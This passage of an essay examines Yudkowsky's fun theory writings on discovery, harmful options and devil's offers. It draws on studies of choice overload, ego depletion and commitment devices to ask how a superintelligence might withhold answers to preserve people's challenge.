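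The same reader objected to leaving emotions alone, because people have already transformed their surroundings without changing their emotions, and it hasn't gone especially well. Yudkowsky doesn't want to keep our present emotions forever either, and doubts that anyone wants to still be craving chocolate-chip cookies when the last sun grows cold. But he wants people to replace the emotions they lose, since a mind that only gave up emotions would become simpler with each loss.

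Changing what people enjoy supplies none of fun theory's four ingredients. At best, it stops people from missing what they lack. That would be terrible if they lost their desire for novelty, as Egan's Peer more or less did. It would be better for the mathematician, who already has challenge and novelty and whose remaining wish is for something only one person can have.

People might not need brain surgery to stop caring who discovered something first. In *Joy in Discovery* (March 2008), Yudkowsky tries to argue them out of it. He accepts that scientists feel euphoric when they solve a great mystery, and thinks much of this may come from months of struggle with a problem they couldn't look up. He objects to what he calls the "exclusivity clause", the idea that a discovery is worth less if somebody else has already made it. He argues that if the universe is infinite, some other Newton may well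 have found gravity before ours did. In that case, either nobody can ever enjoy a discovery, or it doesn't matter what other people know.

The argument is ingenious but has an obvious gap. As one reader pointed out, a neighbour who knows the answer can tell you, unlike a distant Newton. Another reader doubted that people can change their motives at will. A third, who had worked in cryptography, had a better reason to care about being first, which was that finding something everyone else had missed helped them measure their own ability.

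Yudkowsky also concedes that each discovery can be new to your civilisation only once. Someone who wants to tell their own civilisation something new will get little comfort from thinking about other universes.

### Answers within easy reach

Keeping quiet about the proof wouldn't change the mathematician's brain or wishes. But she would know that she could ask for it at any time, like the player in *Harmful Options* who keeps seeing the corridor that bypasses the enemies. One of Yudkowsky's readers gave the real example of *Deus Ex: Human Revolution*, where players can crawl through ventilation shafts to get round almost every obstacle. Players can ignore the shafts, but the reader thought they undermined an otherwise well-designed game. Another reader stopped enjoying adventure games once the solutions were online, because the puzzles were so frustrating that it was impossible not to cheat.

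The first player could refuse the shortcut but enjoyed the game less, while the second couldn't refuse it. Hiding the solutions would help the second player, but it might not help the first, who would still know that the obstacles were optional.

Yudkowsky also argues that having many options does harm. People feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as equal gains, and if you choose one dessert from a menu of 14, you pass up 13. This can't be literally how it works. Suppose each dessert is worth 1 and passing one up feels like losing it, with losses counting double:

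menu of 2: 1 − 2 × 1 = −1

menu of 14: 1 − 2 × 13 = −25

Diners would then prefer restaurants that served only one dessert. Most of us don't mourn every dessert we didn't order, although Yudkowsky says he orders quickly and puts the menu away.

The experimental evidence is mixed. In an experiment from 2000, shoppers were much less likely to buy jam after seeing 24 kinds than after seeing 6, an effect of 0.77 standard deviations. A later experiment with the same numbers of jams and about twice as many people found an effect of 0.02.

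*When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload* (Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman, 2015) disagrees with an earlier meta-analysis about whether choice overload is real. The earlier analysis combined 63 results from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants and found an average effect of 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.12). Published studies tended to report more harm from large assortments than unpublished ones did, which suggests that journals preferred striking results. Chernev and colleagues used 99 observations from 7,202 people and found a significant overall effect after accounting for how complex the options were, how hard the task was, how unsure people were of their preferences, and what goal they had in choosing.

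The two results are compatible if having many options helps some people and hurts others. In the earlier analysis, people who already knew what they liked suffered about half a standard deviation less from having many options. The mathematician knows exactly what she wants, so more options probably wouldn't confuse her.

Yudkowsky also recalls an experiment in which people who turned down a cookie did worse on later mental tests. Later evidence has weakened the proposed explanation that resisting temptation uses up a limited supply of willpower. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Hagger, Chatzisarantis and colleagues, 2016) tested the idea on 2,141 people in 23 laboratories, using a computer task instead of cookies, and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.15). So refusing an answer may not tire people out, even if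 it makes the puzzle less fun.

### A lifetime of temptation

Yudkowsky's *Devil's Offers*, a post of 25 December 2008, discusses offers that could ruin a life rather than just spoil a game. MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] Devil's Offers*, mentions customised drugs and a cheap escape into permanent virtual reality. Yudkowsky's main example comes from John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, in which machines supply almost anything and the law allows every peaceful act. A father warns his son that he could delete his own judgment in one rash moment, and that the law would then forbid anyone to restore it against his will.

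The chance of resisting for a whole lifetime is

chance of never giving in = (1 − q)^n

where q is the chance of giving in to a single offer and n is the number of offers. Someone who gets one offer a day for 80 years receives about 29,220. If they give in only once in 10,000 times on average, they have about a 5% chance of never giving in. To have an even chance over a thousand years, they could give in only about once in 527,000 times. The formula assumes that people never get better at refusing, which is too pessimistic, but one lapse is enough and they may have a very long time in which to make it.

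Yudkowsky once thought a benevolent superintelligence should offer people many options and do as they asked. He later decided he had believed this largely because it was easy to sell. He now accepts that such a superintelligence might not offer certain choices.

People could also limit their own options, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. One decision on a good day would then replace 29,220 decisions on good and bad days. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested something similar in the Philippines. Smokers were offered a savings account that would give their deposits to charity unless they passed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% accepted, but smokers who got the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass than smokers who didn't get it. If the offer affected only the people who accepted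 it, it raised their chances by 3 / 0.11 ≈ 27 percentage points.

People don't always bind themselves in the best way. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002), in *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance*, found that many students chose binding early deadlines for their essays when they could have handed everything in at the end of the course. In a second experiment, on proofreading, people who set their own deadlines did better than those with only a final deadline, but worse than those given evenly spaced deadlines by the experimenters. So a superintelligence might choose people's limits better than they could themselves, but people would then have less control over their lives.

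For a solitary project, self-binding seems good enough. The mathematician could ask the superintelligence to withhold the proof for ten years, even if she begged for it, and it would be much harder to persuade than a friend. This would protect the challenge and novelty of her work. It wouldn't engage her senses, and it would protect her strength only if the machine also agreed not to do the work for her. She might also spend ten years on a problem she would have been happier abandoning.

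Yudkowsky's own remedy goes further. *31 Laws of Fun* proposes that "dangerous options need correspondingly difficult locks", so that by the time people can do something dangerous by themselves, they understand it well enough not to. For example, nobody would sell you a kit for stimulating your brain's pleasure centres, or tell you where they are, so you would have to learn the neuroscience. Yudkowsky suggests that a ruling superintelligence might also ban standard textbooks in some fields, so that people had to make the discoveries themselves, and he counts the joy of discovery as a further benefit. He admits that by this point he is inventing plots for novels. But the suggestion shows why self-binding isn't always enough, because a textbook makes the lock easier to open for everyone, including people who never asked for it.

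### One hundred people and one answer

Suppose 100 people each want to solve the same puzzle and ask a superintelligence not to tell them the answer. Another person asks for the answer, gets it and publishes it. The superintelligence has kept its promises, but the hundred have lost something.

| | Before the answer is public | After the answer is public |
|---|---|---|
| How many can learn by solving the puzzle? | 100 | 100, if they all ignore the answer |
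| How many have a chance of being first? | 100 | 0 |

If the 100 people were equally good at puzzles, each has lost a 1% chance of being first. That isn't a great loss for any one person, since 99 were going to miss out anyway. Looking away from the answer lets them go on learning, but it can't prevent this loss.

In a large population, somebody is almost bound to publish. If each person has a probability p of doing so, the chance that at least one of N people does is

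1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 1/1,000, this is about 10% for 100 people and more than 99.99% for 10,000.

People can decide individually whether to accept personal help, but they have to decide together about discoveries. A woman who wants to build her own boat can tell the superintelligence not to help, and this works even if her neighbours all order theirs ready-made. If she wanted to race it, she might need the agreement of the people she raced against, but no one else's. The hundred puzzlers can't protect themselves by forming a club, because an outsider can still publish the answer.

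A superintelligence can't avoid taking sides by doing what each person asks. If it gives the answer to anyone who wants it, the one person who publishes it gets their way over the hundred, and if it refuses everyone, the hundred get their way over someone who may only have been curious. In a comment under *Harmful Options*, Yudkowsky wrote that adults are very rarely justified in removing the choices of other adults who haven't chosen to trust them. He made an exception for parents and children, and hinted that superhuman minds might be different too. Even so, a ban on asking would be hard to justify to the curious person and impossible to justify if the answer could cure somebody.

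A gentler arrangement would be for the superintelligence to give each of the hundred a different puzzle of the same kind, although this would suit crosswords better than problems like the Riemann hypothesis. Another would be for people to agree on a fixed delay, perhaps ten years for any result in pure mathematics. In *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky praises courts for following precedent because people can plan around predictable rules, and a mathematician could likewise plan around a fixed delay. But everyone else would also have to wait ten years, and somebody would have to judge in advance which results had little enough practical use to be delayed.

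None of these arrangements would keep the puzzle open for long. Eventually one of the hundred would solve it and probably want to tell people. The other 99 would then have to avoid a public answer, just as if the superintelligence had published it.
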